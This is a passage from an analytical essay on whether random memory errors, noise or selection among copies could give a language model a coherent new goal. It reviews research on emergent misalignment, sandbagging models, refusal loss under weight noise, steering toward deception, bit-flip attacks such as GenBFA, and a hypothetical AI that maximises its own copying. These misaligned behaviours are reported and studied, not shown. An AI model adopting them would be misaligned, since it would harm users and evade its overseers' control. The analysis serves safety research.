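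Their most successful methods used importance sampling, which means drawing more samples from where the rare event is likely and then correcting for it. Suppose a model has 1 million bits, 20 of which would produce some behavior if flipped, and all 20 are among the 1,000 bits with the largest gradients. If we test only those 1,000, one flip in 50 succeeds. A random flip would land in this group one time in 1,000, so we divide by 1,000 and get 1 in 50,000, the true rate for random flips.

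But if another 80 working bits lie outside the group, we never test them, and the estimate is five times too low. Giving every bit some chance of being tested removes this error on average, but a limited sample may still miss those 80.

Wu and Hilton also tried fitting a probability distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolating to its rare extremes. One method splits the activity into two parts, treats them as independent and recombines them, so 65,536 samples yield more than 4 billion artificial ones. This does not require finding an example of the rare event. It did worse than importance sampling in their tests, but better than ordinary sampling.

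Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest outputs, while the recombination method tends to overestimate them. They propose breaking a rare event into a chain of more likely steps:

chance of the event = chance of reaching level 1 × chance of reaching level 2 from level 1 × …

At each level, the method discards the samples that fall short, copies the rest, and varies the copies slightly while keeping them typical of what the model would normally produce. This splits an event with a chance of 1 in a billion into nine steps with a chance of 1 in 10 each. The method often did best when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted as much worse, the recombination method could do better, because its errors were overestimates.

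Researchers could in principle use these methods on weights. *ISimDL* (2023) applies importance sampling to simulated bit flips in neural networks, to test how robust they are with fewer simulations. Weights have one advantage over text, which is that importance sampling requires knowing how likely each sample would ordinarily be, and for independent random flips we can calculate this exactly. For a behavior with a chance of 1 in 10^20, a chain of 20 steps with 1,000 altered models at each would involve 20,000 models, plus the work of varying them between steps. Loss of refusal would be a good first case, since researchers can already score it automatically.

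The probability of a coherent goal change is harder to estimate this way, because the chain needs a score that rises before the change is complete. For refusals, that score can be the probability a model assigns to a harmful answer, which can rise long before the model gives one. Nobody has a comparable score for how close a model is to pursuing a different goal across many situations with its abilities intact. If the new goal needed several parts that had no visible effect until all were in place, there would be no progress to select for among the altered models, and the estimate would probably be zero.

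Such an estimate would also be hard to check. Wu and Hilton could compare their estimates with the results of billions of runs, and they used the known probabilities to adjust each method's output before scoring it. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. There is not yet a confirmed case of a goal change to test a method on.

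## Can random change switch on a disposition the model already has?

A chatbot will play a villain or a zealot when prompted to, so it can already behave like someone with different goals. A random weight change might only have to make one of these existing ways of behaving the default, rather than build a new goal. If many weight settings that do this lie close to the model's ordinary weights, coherent goal changes could be far more common than the odds of hitting one particular set of bits suggest.

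### Better variants are common near large models

Gan and Isola added random noise to pretrained language models and counted how many of the noisy copies did better on a task. They call this share the solution density:

solution density = chance that a noisy copy scores at least m points above the original

The noise added to each weight had a typical size of 0.005. Across Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, the density rose with model size for every margin m tested. With a margin of zero, almost none of the smallest model's copies matched the original on grade-school math, while 64 percent of the largest model's copies did. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, the share rose from 8 percent for the smallest model to 60 percent for the largest.

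The 64 percent is not very remarkable, because about half of the copies would match or beat the original by luck if noise only changed which borderline problems a model got right. The figure mainly shows that a large model can tolerate noise that severely damages a small one. Gains of at least five points are better evidence, because luck rarely adds that much on a long test, and the share of copies with such gains also rose with model size.

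Gan and Isola also ranked 500 noisy copies on seven tasks, covering math, programming, story writing and chemistry. The copies that gained most on one task tended to lose on others. They measured this with

discordance = 1 − average correlation between the rankings on different tasks

which is 0 if every task ranks the copies in the same order and 1 if the rankings are unrelated. It rose with model size, and they concluded that large models have specialists all around them. But luck would also produce unrelated rankings. In a small model, noise that does damage lowers all the scores together, so the rankings agree. A large model could lose that agreement simply because the noise no longer damages it much.

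Stronger evidence comes from RandOpt, a method that makes up to 5,000 noisy copies of a model, scores each on 200 practice problems, keeps the best 50 and has them vote on new problems. It mostly matched or beat standard training methods that used the same amount of computation. It failed on a very small model and on one without pretraining.

Part of the gain came from better formatting. The math test's strict grader required the answer to follow a particular marker, and some copies had just become better at putting it there. For a model with 3 billion weights, 19.0 points of the improvement came from formatting and 12.3 from solving problems that the original model had got wrong. Gan and Isola doubt that the models had been hiding abilities, as Tice and colleagues' sandbagging models did, because RandOpt also improved an OLMo model whose training data are public.

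A toy experiment by Gan and Isola suggests that the useful variants come from variety in the training data. They trained a small network to continue curves, such as straight lines, sine waves and sawtooth waves. Then they made 1,000 copies, added random noise to each copy's weights, and tested how each continued a straight line. When the network had trained on many kinds of curve, the copies continued the line in many different ways, and the best few fitted it well. When it had trained only on straight lines, nearly all copies produced the same correct line. When it had not been trained at all, the noise hardly changed its output.

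Language models train on text by people with many different characters and aims, so the noisy copies of a language model might differ in character as well as in skill. Gan and Isola mention "thickets of personalities" as a possibility, but they measured only scores on tasks.

### Much of the gain doesn't require changing the weights

A language model chooses each next piece of text by scoring every candidate. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) left the weights unchanged and added a fixed random number to each candidate's score. Each "copy" was the same network with its own list of random numbers, so one might be slightly more likely to write "therefore" and another "so". They then selected the best copies and had them vote, as in RandOpt.

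This worked about as well as changing the weights. On a set of competition math problems, it raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's score from 63.3 to 81.3 percent, while adding noise to all the weights raised the score to 74.7 percent with the same number of copies. In a larger comparison of 28 combinations of model and task, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22, and each did better in three of the other six. Dufour and colleagues also sampled answers from the unaltered model and took a vote, which scored 77.7 percent on the competition problems.

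Much of RandOpt's success with strong models comes from voting among fifty altered copies, whereas a memory error produces only one altered model. Gan and Isola's best single copy still beat the original model by a good margin, but it did substantially worse than the group.

Selection mattered more with weaker models, but it did not always select for expertise. On a chemistry test, a model with 1.5 billion weights never scored above 6.9 percent with voting alone, while selected noisy copies of it reached 24.9 percent. Those copies gave the most common answer 76 percent of the time, and always giving that answer would have scored 31.9 percent. The search had found a useful habit, not knowledge of chemistry. Random changes may well be able to switch on habits this simple, but repeating one answer is very different from having a goal.

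Dufour and colleagues' explanation is that small weight changes act mainly by shifting the candidates' scores in proportion to the size of the change. They tested how well this proportional rule predicts which choices of text the noise alters:

| Noise per weight | Altered choices that the rule reproduces |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 90% |
| 0.002 | 76% |
| 0.004 | 47% |
| 0.006 | 25% |

Gan and Isola measured solution density at 0.005, where the rule would probably miss more than half of the altered choices. Dufour and colleagues also limited their language experiments to models of up to 7 billion weights, while the model with the highest density has 32 billion. They accept that useful variants may exist near the pretrained weights, and their only objection is that the gains don't require them.

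### Many trained behaviors are one constant push away

Training a model for a new task changes its activations, and the change could in principle be different for every input. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, found that it is mostly the same. They trained models with LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction ΔW to each table of weights. If z is the activation that a table multiplies and μ is the average of z over many inputs, the effect of the correction splits into two parts:

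ΔWz = ΔWμ + ΔW(z − μ)

The first part is a constant push. When Gröger and colleagues kept only that part, 18 models retained 85 percent of their gains on 17 tasks. They then trained constant pushes directly, one per layer, and added them to the activations at every position in the text. Average accuracy was 74.6 percent, compared with 74.5 percent for ordinary LoRA and 62.0 percent without training. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, the pushes totaled about 43,000 numbers.

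A constant push cannot contain a separate instruction for each question. The original model must already have been able to produce whatever differs between its answers, and the push only put it in a state where it did so.

Random weight noise E can also produce a constant push, because Ez splits into Eμ + E(z − μ) in the same way, and Eμ is the same for every input. Gröger and colleagues found that LoRA corrections with random weights also moved different inputs in much the same direction. On the 17 tasks, the cosine between the movement for one input and the shared movement averaged 0.84, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. So weight noise may be more like the constant pushes that Korznikov and colleagues used against refusals than one would expect. But the random pushes had a cosine of only 0.06 with the trained ones, so they consistently moved the model in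 a direction almost unrelated to the task.

Gröger and colleagues took a trained push on a model's activations, not its weights, then varied its strength and rotated it away from its original direction. The region of a behavior consists of the altered pushes that keep at least half of the trained effect, and its size is the share of tested strengths and angles that do so. In the typical case, a push kept at least half of the trained effect between 0.61 and 1.86 times the trained strength, and up to 50 degrees from the trained direction.

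Nearly all directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles to any given one. In the model with 1.5 billion weights, each push has 1,536 components, and the chance that a random direction falls within 50 degrees of a particular one is below 1 in 10^170. The full set of directions that produce the behavior must be much larger than this region, though, because in one model, pushes trained separately for the same behavior had a cosine of only 0.13, or about 83 degrees, and pushes on the line between them still worked.

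### Random search found formats, not characters

Gröger and colleagues then tested whether adding random noise to a model's weights would produce each of nine behaviors. For each model, they made 300 noisy copies at each of up to three noise levels, kept the 20 that scored best on 32 test items, and retested those on 64 new items. A copy counted as an expert if it still wrote fluently and scored at least 0.10 higher than the original model.

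The search found no expert for any combination of model and behavior in the quarter with the narrowest regions. In the quarter with the widest regions, it found at least one expert for 17 percent of combinations, or about seven. The chance that any single noisy copy shows the behavior must be much lower than 17 percent, since the search covered hundreds of copies.

| Behavior | Score with trained push | Models (of 18) where random search found an expert |
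|---|---|---|
| Repeat the input | 0.99 | 3 |
| Answer in bullet points | 0.89 | 4 |
| Answer from a fixed table of words | 0.86 | 0 |
| Return the last word of the input | 0.85 | 0 |
| Replace the first letter by a fixed cipher | 0.80 | 0 |
| Repeat the input if a condition holds | 0.78 | 5 |
| Answer in French | 0.43 | 0 |
| Answer as a pirate | 0.29 | 0 |
| Answer as a grumpy critic | 0.19 | 0 |

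French, the pirate and the grumpy critic had the narrowest regions, and random search didn't find them in any model. Of the nine, only the pirate and the critic resemble character traits. This is the most direct evidence available on whether random noise switches on a personality, and it suggests that noise does so less readily than it switches on a format.

But the test was harder for the characters. The trained push raised the grumpy critic's score by only 0.19, so a noisy copy needed more than half of the trained effect to count as an expert, while about a ninth was enough for bullet points. The scores for French and the two characters also measured how many words an answer shared with a model answer, so a copy that was grumpy in its own words might have scored badly. Even if the search would have detected every success, 300 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 1 percent.

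The regions for characters may be narrow because other characters crowd them. When Gröger and colleagues rotated the push for one trait toward a random direction, it lost half its effect at about 44 degrees, compared with about 26 degrees when they rotated it toward the push for another trait. Chatbot training seems to widen the regions. In OLMo-2-7B, the region covered on average 40 percent of the pushes they tested in the base model and about 80 percent after instruction training. If wider regions are easier to hit, random changes may switch on dispositions more easily in a chatbot than in a base model.

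Constructed pushes can bring out unpleasant dispositions. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, computed pushes for 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B by comparing its activations on contrasting examples. For misaligned behaviors such as deception and manipulation, the pushes scored 71 out of 100 on average, slightly more than asking for the behavior in the prompt. Across all behaviors, though, the coherence of the answers fell from about 88 with prompts to 49 with pushes, and their relevance fell from around 80 to 44. A model in that state has lost too many abilities to pass for one with a new goal. Some of the damage may come from how the pushes were computed, since Gröger and colleagues' trained pushes worked much better than computed ones.

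### Narrow training can make a model broadly malicious

The models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code look even more like examples of switching on something already present. They gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The code examples contained no advice about boredom or marriage, so the content of those answers must have come from earlier training. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that others have since produced it in several model families, with training data ranging from incorrect advice to innocuous-looking aesthetic preferences.

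The change that produces it can be very simple. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) got the effect with a single rank-1 adapter, the smallest kind of LoRA correction. It consists of two lists of numbers, a and b, and changes the output of one table of weights by

change in output = b × (a · x)

where a · x is a single number that measures how well the input x matches the list a. If a · x is similar for most inputs, this is close to a constant push in the direction b. For a table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, the adapter consists of 10,000 numbers, but it changes all 25 million weights in the table in a coordinated way.

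All of these changes were optimized, although nobody had to optimize for malice. Gradient descent set every number in the adapter, and a random rank-1 change of the same size would almost certainly point in a different direction. The experiments therefore show that a small weight change can make a model broadly malicious, but not how often random changes would do so.

A popular explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and later training selects a helpful assistant from them. Harmful examples would then shift the selection toward a nastier character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers a different possibility, that harmful training damages the model's ability to keep its characters distinct.

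There is some evidence that the pretrained model shapes the result. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared the harmlessness of misaligned models' answers with that of the raw pretrained model's answers to the same questions. The correlation averaged about 0.3, so the pretrained model's scores account for roughly a tenth of the variation between questions. They also varied the training schedule for a model that learned to give risky financial advice, and found none that taught the advice equally well with much less broad misalignment.

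Zhang and colleagues cite a result by Soligo and colleagues that may explain this. By measures of efficiency and stability, it is easier for a model to become broadly misaligned than to become misaligned on only one topic. If broad misalignment also requires a smaller weight change, random noise should produce it more often than narrow misalignment. Both could still be far too distant from the original weights for random noise to reach in practice.

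### How robust is emergent misalignment?

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect with financial advice but found that it depends on superficial features of the data. In their first runs, about 40 examples of good advice were enough to realign the model, and further bad advice then had little effect. However, the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the recovered model again.

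*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that adding one or a few random pieces of text to the end of a prompt can also substantially change how misaligned the answer is. If a model had a coherent new goal, its answers should not depend so much on a few meaningless characters.

Researchers usually measure misalignment by having another language model rate answers to a small set of questions. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Gupta and colleagues, who found that the measured rates of misalignment change when a different judge or threshold is used to score the same answers, and that these rates do not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

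Domingues and colleagues built a larger test to address these problems, with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehavior. It leaves out items on the topic of the training data and scores coherence, ability and refusal separately. They trained eight models on thirteen harmful datasets and compared most of them with models trained on good answers to the same prompts. The models trained on good answers showed almost no misalignment, so the effect seems to be real. But models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways. If training had switched on one villainous character with one set of goals, we would expect the models to resemble each other more.

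Emergent misalignment is therefore good evidence that large models already have harmful dispositions that an optimizer can easily switch on. It is weaker evidence about goals, because the behavior is inconsistent and varies with the prompt. Nobody seems to have run the obvious test of random change, which is to add noise to the weights of several thousand copies of a chatbot and give each copy these questions and a test of its abilities. In existing experiments, random noise has mainly switched off refusal. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) lists hardware faults among the ordinary disturbances that might weaken safety training.

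### When a single minus sign reversed the objective

The extreme case of switching would be a system with one control point that determines its goal. A training accident at OpenAI in 2019 gives an idea of what that might look like. Researchers were training GPT-2, an early language model, to write text that people would rate highly. The training was supposed to maximize

reward − β × drift

where the reward is a prediction of the human rating, the drift is how far the model has moved from its original way of writing, and β sets how much the drift counts. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the drift penalty, and the text stayed natural. In effect, the model was learning to maximize

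−reward − β × drift

The raters were told to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the run, so they discovered the problem only after training had finished.

The result comes close to a coherent goal change because the model stayed fluent, behaved the same way on every prompt, and worked toward the opposite of the intended goal. A tiny error caused all of this, but that does not by itself show that one flipped bit in a finished model could do the same.

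But the minus sign was in the training program, not in the model, so training kept adjusting GPT-2's weights, step by step, toward text that was worse by the raters' standards. This was an optimized change with the wrong target. If a sign had instead flipped in the finished weights, the model would have gone on writing as before, because only one number among many would have changed and no optimizer would have made further changes in the same direction.

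Some systems do have a separate component that controls what they aim for. A traditional chess program searches through possible moves and uses a separate formula to score the resulting positions. If the sign of that score flips, the program will use its skill to lose. Similarly, if an AI agent wrote several plans and used a separate reward model to choose the best, reversing the reward would make it choose the worst plan every time. Flipping one bit might be enough to do this, and the agent's abilities would remain intact.

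Even then, a random flip would seldom hit that one bit among billions. An explicit goal variable therefore makes a flip in the right place more likely to have a coherent effect, but doesn't make the right place much easier to hit.

If a language model has no such variable, its goals are probably spread over many weights, as Belrose and Pope suppose, so a model partway through a reversal would look confused rather than committed to a new goal.

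Gröger and colleagues' results show that one push can still change a behavior that depends on many weights. But a bit flip usually can't adjust such a push directly, because 13 of their 18 models have no stored constants inside their layers. In those models, the push has to come from changes to weights that multiply the input. One flipped weight can provide an almost constant push if it multiplies an activation that is large for every input, but that push reaches only one component of the layer's output, while a trained push typically involves thousands.

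### Selecting what is prepared and building what is new

Whether a random change could plausibly produce a new goal depends on how far pretraining has already prepared the model for that goal. Gröger and colleagues ran an experiment with simple rules that distinguishes whether pretraining had done this preparation. A model saw a list of made-up words and had to give one of three answers, according to a rule based on a feature such as the first letter of the list or the number of vowels. Before any further training, they checked whether a linear formula could read the right answer from the model's activations. If it could, the model was already computing what the rule required.

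The formula worked for the first letter and the number of words, and a constant push then taught the model these rules well enough to answer correctly on 70 to 100 percent of new lists. The formula did little better than guessing for the number of vowels, and so did the push, which scored 36 to 40 percent where guessing gives 33. A larger LoRA correction reached 52 and 55 percent in the two models where it was tested, because it could add some of the missing computation. Across all 24 combinations of model and rule, a push never taught a rule on which the formula failed.

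The same difference appears during pretraining. Gröger and colleagues tried to make OLMo-2-7B answer in 42 non-Latin writing systems when it had trained on only 9 billion tokens (pieces of text). A constant push succeeded with 7 or 8 of them, while LoRA succeeded with at least 40. After 105 billion tokens, the push succeeded with 38 to 41. An optimizer could thus build the ability early, but a push could select it only after pretraining had built it.

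Random noise can sometimes switch on a disposition the model already has, but it could build a missing computation only by luck. The random search mostly fits this pattern. It found bullet points and repetition, which the models already knew how to produce, and it never found the cipher or the word table, whose rules were arbitrary. But it also missed French, which many of the models could presumably write.

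It is hard to decide when pretraining has already prepared a model to have a goal. Models are trained on text about many people who lie for money or plot revenge, so they can probably imitate one for a page without learning anything new. It is less clear that pretraining prepares a model to pursue the same goal while planning a trip, writing code and answering a medical question, when none of the prompts mentions that goal. Predicting fiction rarely requires this, and the malicious answers in the emergent misalignment experiments don't show it.

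Researchers could test this by training a constant push toward this kind of persistent goal, then checking whether it works on unrelated tasks when the instructions direct the model toward something else. If it did, they could measure the region around it and search nearby weights at random, as Gröger and colleagues did in their pirate experiment. If an optimized push failed, a random change would probably have to build part of the goal from scratch.

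## What happens with many copies, repeated errors and selection?

Even a very rare change becomes likely somewhere if enough copies of a model run for long enough. As long as the copies don't influence one another,

expected cases = copies × uncorrected errors per copy × chance per error

Suppose a billion copies each suffer one uncorrected error a year. If one error in 10^12 changes a model's goal coherently, we should expect 0.001 cases a year, or one every thousand years. If one error in 10^8 does, we should expect ten a year. Both chances are far too small for us to tell apart with a few hundred trials.

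The formula assumes that each error hits an intact model, but errors that accumulate in the same copy will usually ruin it first. In *RangeGuard*, Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits in the weights and activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Its score on a science test dropped noticeably when one bit in 10^10 was wrong, which is about 13 weight bits in a model of that size. At one in 10^9, or about 130 weight bits, the score fell to the level of guessing in every trial. A copy that picked up one error a year and was never restored would probably be useless within a few decades.

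### How often do memory errors happen?

Measurements can replace the assumed rate of one error a year, but they vary enormously. For *Unprotected Computing*, Bautista-Gomez, Zyulkyarov and colleagues monitored about 900 small computers without memory error correction in 2015 and 2016. Whenever a computer was idle, a program filled its memory with a known pattern and checked it for changes. Leaving out one broken machine, they counted over 55,000 separate errors in 12,135 terabyte-hours (one terabyte of memory watched for one hour is one terabyte-hour).

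A model with 8 billion weights in bfloat16 takes up 0.016 terabytes, which comes to about 140 terabyte-hours a year. At the average error rate, it would have about 640 errors a year. But three machines caused nearly all the errors behind that average, and the other machines had fewer than 30 in total. On those other machines, the same model would have at most about one error every three years.

Errors are just as uneven in GPUs, the chips that run most large models. *Characterizing GPU Memory Errors* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues) reports 193 corrected single-bit errors per GPU per year on one supercomputer and 9 on another. *Removing Obstacles before Breaking Through the Memory Wall* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports that 808 of some 60,000 memory chips produced all 466 million corrected errors recorded over two years.

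The hardware repaired those errors before they could affect anything, so the calculation should use the rate of errors that the hardware doesn't repair. Ko and colleagues report that uncorrectable memory errors interrupted the training of Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs 72 times in 54 days, or once per 34 years of GPU time. These errors stopped the program instead of changing a weight unnoticed. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that silent data corruption, which means wrong results that the hardware doesn't flag, caused six interruptions over 54 days of the same training, or one per 400 years of GPU time.

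With one GPU per copy, a billion copies would suffer 2.5 million silent errors a year. If each error had a 1 in 10^8 chance of changing an AI's goals coherently, we should expect such a change about every 40 years. At 1 in 10^12, we should expect one about every 400,000 years. The true error rate could be higher, because some silent errors are never detected. The rate of errors that change the stored weights could be lower, because many silent errors are miscalculations that leave the weights intact.

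Miscalculations during training also affect the weights, and every copy of the finished model would inherit the result. Meta (2025) describes how corrupted values can spread from one machine to the others as if they were correct, and how the effects can take weeks or months to appear. However, there are far fewer chances for this to happen. *LLM-PRISM* cites an estimate of one silent error every week or two during the training of Google's Gemini, so a run of several months might have 20. If each error had a 1 in 10^8 chance of changing the goal, this would happen in one training run in 5 million. Further training would also tend to undo changes that make the model worse at its training task.

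Real errors may also do less damage than simulated ones. About 90 percent of the corrupted bits in Bautista-Gomez and colleagues' study had changed from 1 to 0. The highest exponent bit of a typical bfloat16 weight is 0, and the weight becomes enormous only if that bit changes to 1. If a stored 1 is nine times as likely to flip as a stored 0, a flip in our earlier weight of 0.0234375 has a 1 in 64 chance of hitting the highest exponent bit, instead of 1 in 16. Most of the study's errors came from a single faulty machine, so other hardware may behave differently. But if the pattern is common, more altered copies would survive than most simulations suggest.

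### How error correction works

Error correction stores extra bits that reveal where an error is. Take the four data bits 1, 0, 1 and 1, and put them in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of a row of seven. Positions 1, 2 and 4 hold check bits, which we choose so that each of these groups contains an even number of ones:

| Check bit | Positions in its group | Stored bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
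| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |

When the computer reads the row back, it counts the ones in each group again. If the bit in position 6 has flipped, the groups for check bits 2 and 4 have odd counts. Adding 2 and 4 gives 6, the position of the error, so the computer flips that bit back.

If the bits in positions 5 and 6 have both flipped, the groups of check bits 1 and 2 have odd counts. Since 1 and 2 add up to 3, the computer flips the bit in position 3, which was correct, and three bits are now wrong. One more check bit covering the whole row lets the computer detect that two bits have flipped, although it can't repair them. *Cerberus* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of code the most common one for main memory. A typical version adds 8 check bits to every 64 data bits. Three flips can still look like one, and the computer then makes a wrong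 correction without warning.

Layers of error correction can interfere with each other. Some memory chips correct single errors internally before the processor applies its own code. Kim and colleagues cite an estimate that the chip's code turns about 45 percent of double errors into triple errors, and that the processor then treats about 55 percent of those as single errors. About a quarter of double errors would then corrupt data without being detected. DDR5, a newer memory standard, limits the problem by confining each wrong correction to a small block of data.

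A checksum protects a whole file. A computer calculates a short number from all the weights and stores it separately. Whoever loads a copy repeats the calculation. If the numbers differ, they discard the copy and fetch another. With a good 256-bit checksum, about one random corruption in 10^77 would go unnoticed. But a checksum can't repair a damaged copy or catch errors that happen after the check, so a running model also needs protected memory or regular reloading.

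### Could weights stay unchanged for a billion years?

Forethought argues that error correction can make errors extremely unlikely even over billions of years. If a computer stores each bit several times and takes a majority vote, the chance that most copies are wrong falls exponentially with the number of copies. More efficient codes need much less extra storage. A computer can protect calculations in the same way by running each step on several pieces of hardware and passing on the most common result. The hardware needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

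We can check the claim about storage with the average error rate in the unprotected computers, which was about 1.4 × 10^−11 per bit per day, including the three bad machines. Suppose that a computer stores each bit three times and resets every group of three to its majority value once a day. A group then goes wrong only if two of its bits flip on the same day:

chance per group per day = 3 × (1.4 × 10^−11)² ≈ 6 × 10^−22

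For models with 8 billion weights in bfloat16, this gives:

| Times each bit is stored | Errors per model per year | Errors per year in a billion models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 640 | 640 billion |
| 3 | about 3 in 10^8 | about 30 |
| 5 | about 1 in 10^18 | about 1 in 10^9 |

With five copies of each bit, a billion models would together have about one error in a billion years, and that error would probably have no effect.

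This calculation assumes that bits fail independently. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues found over 26,000 errors that coincided with another error in the same machine, and one such event corrupted 36 bits. Copies of a bit on the same chip would therefore sometimes fail together. Forethought accepts that bits would not fail independently in larger accidents, such as a meteor hitting the computer, and recommends keeping copies in many places. Separating the copies would not protect against a bug in the voting program, because the same bug could corrupt every copy.

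Forethought also points out that error correction can't prevent changes that result from correct processing. If an AI system keeps learning, its weights change, and its goals might shift even if no bit ever flips by accident.

### Would anyone pay for it?

Error correction takes storage, time and money. Kim and colleagues calculate that the three layers in a typical DDR5 system add about 33 percent to storage and 41 percent to the data transferred. They note that cheap or low-power systems often leave out the processor's layer. The fast memory in AI chips usually has weaker codes than ordinary memory, which Wu and colleagues attribute to cost and complexity. A group that stored everything five times might lose out to competitors that accepted some errors.

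But only the master copy of the weights needs that much protection, and storing an 8-billion-weight model five times takes only 80 gigabytes. The running copies can use ordinary memory if they regularly reload from the master and compare checksums. Competitors also have their own reason to prevent errors, since most errors with any visible effect do damage.

That gives them a reason to prevent damage, but less reason to prevent every change. Some engineers already propose cutting costs on this basis. *Breaking the HBM Bit Cost Barrier* (Xie, Ul Haq and colleagues, 2025) suggests removing error correction from inside the memory chips and leaving it to the memory controller. With one raw bit in 1,000 wrong, the proposed system kept at least 94 percent of its error-free accuracy on both reported tests. Meta lists running the most error-tolerant layers on unprotected hardware as an option.

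Ko and colleagues go further and protect only the rough size of each number. If a flip moves a number out of its original range, the computer replaces the number with a typical value from that range. It ignores all other flips. This prevents the enormous values that wreck a model but lets smaller changes through.

Engineers judge all of these designs by accuracy. A design that preserves accuracy without preserving the exact weights would prevent most breakdowns, but it might not prevent a goal change that leaves the model's abilities intact. Forethought claims only that preserving values for very long periods is feasible, and the storage calculation supports this. The calculation doesn't show whether people would insist on exact copies when approximate ones work just as well.

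### Reaching a rare target in small steps

The calculations so far assume that an altered copy is no more likely to be copied than any other. If people or machines copy altered models more often, a model with part of a change can multiply before the next part occurs.

Suppose that a new goal requires three particular changes, and that each error has a 1 in 10^8 chance of producing any given one of them. A billion copies again suffer one error each per year. Without selection, each copy has about a t × 10^−8 chance of having a given change after t years, so

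expected copies with all three = 10^9 × (t × 10^−8)³

This reaches 1 after 100,000 years. By then, every copy would have accumulated about 100,000 errors and would have stopped working long before.

Suppose that copies inherit errors and that each of the three changes makes a model multiply 10 percent faster per month than its rivals. The first change appears about ten times a year. One altered model takes ln(10^9)/ln(1.1) ≈ 217 months, or 18 years, to produce a billion descendants. By then, nearly all the copies have the first change, and the second starts to appear among them about ten times a year. All three changes spread to nearly all the copies in about 55 years, as long as selection also removes copies damaged by other errors.

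Selection can steer random changes in a large language model, as it does in evolution strategies, the method behind the Sudoku training described earlier. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, the method raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on the Countdown number puzzle from 8.1 to 61.2 percent, while the best standard reinforcement-learning run reached 51.3 percent. It also helped a Qwen model with half a billion weights that could solve almost no puzzles at the start, raising its score from 0.1 to 14.4 percent.

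However, evolution strategies average the noise from all the copies, which cancels much of the irrelevant change. In a population that only copies its most successful members, those members pass on all of their errors. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* cites encouraging results from an algorithm that used only mutation and selection, in networks with up to about four million weights. A similar method did worse than ordinary training in a network where it adjusted 9.5 million weights. Evolution strategies may therefore overstate what unplanned copying could achieve with noise in every weight, though single bit flips cause much less irrelevant change.

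Evolutionary search can also work directly on bit flips. GenBFA, which also appeared as AttentionBreaker, used it to find the three flips mentioned earlier that ruined a Llama 3 model. A model with 8 billion 8-bit weights has about 4 × 10^31 possible sets of three flips, so no search could try more than a tiny fraction of them. An evolutionary search varies the best candidates it has found so far and scores the results. GenBFA scored candidates by the damage they did. The same approach might find flips that produce a coherent new goal if somebody could score progress toward one.

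### What selection can detect

Selection can act only on differences that affect which models get copied. If a company copies the versions that score best on a test, it selects for high scores, however the models get them. RandOpt's single round of selection on a chemistry test, for example, favored models that kept giving one common answer. Copying the versions that customers like best selects for pleasing customers. A model that had acquired a different goal but did the same work would gain no advantage.

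Selection would probably favor the loss of a restraint more easily than a new goal. A single random change is more likely to remove a restraint than to build a goal, and some users would prefer a model that never refuses. A new goal might need several changes, and selection could help them accumulate only if each one made the model more likely to be copied.

Selection can favor consistency across situations if the score measures it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) used evolution strategies to train a model's knowledge of what it knows. The score depended on how the model's answer to a question related to its separate answer about its own knowledge. Standard training on individual examples is poorly suited to such a score. In principle, a score could also reward pursuing one goal across many tasks, but companies copying models for ordinary commercial purposes would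 have no reason to use one.

Repeated errors would also favor behaviors that survive further errors. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* reports that models trained with evolution strategies exploited flaws in the scoring less than models trained with reinforcement learning did. The paper attributes this to evolution strategies improving a group of nearby models instead of a single one, so a trick that needs exact weights helps little. But a robust behavior doesn't have to serve a new goal, and the original goal might be the most robust.

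Selection would directly favor a new goal that caused a model to be copied more. The clearest case would be an AI system that controlled its own copying and began trying to make as many copies of itself as possible. Even a slight tendency to copy itself more would produce more copies with that tendency, so the goal could develop gradually.

### Do damaged copies simply disappear?

When damage is visible, selection mostly removes the altered models, because most changes with any effect are harmful, and the population of copies stays where it is. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) describes GPUs that respond to an uncorrectable memory error by replacing the faulty row of memory with a spare or by shutting down the affected program. These measures kept the GPU running about 70 percent of the time. They can also fail, and one memory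 error recurred for 17 days before anyone dealt with it.

The share of altered copies in a population depends on how quickly somebody removes them. If removal is reasonably fast,

share altered ≈ rate at which alterations appear / rate at which they are removed

Suppose that each copy has one error a year, that one error in 16 ruins a copy, and that operators replace ruined copies after a day on average. About one copy in 5,800 would then be ruined at any time. Suppose also that one error in 10^8 gives a copy a new goal. Among a billion copies, this would happen about ten times a year. If operators replaced these copies after a day too, an average of 0.03 copies would have a new goal at any time. But if nobody noticed and each copy stayed in use for ten years, there would be about 100.

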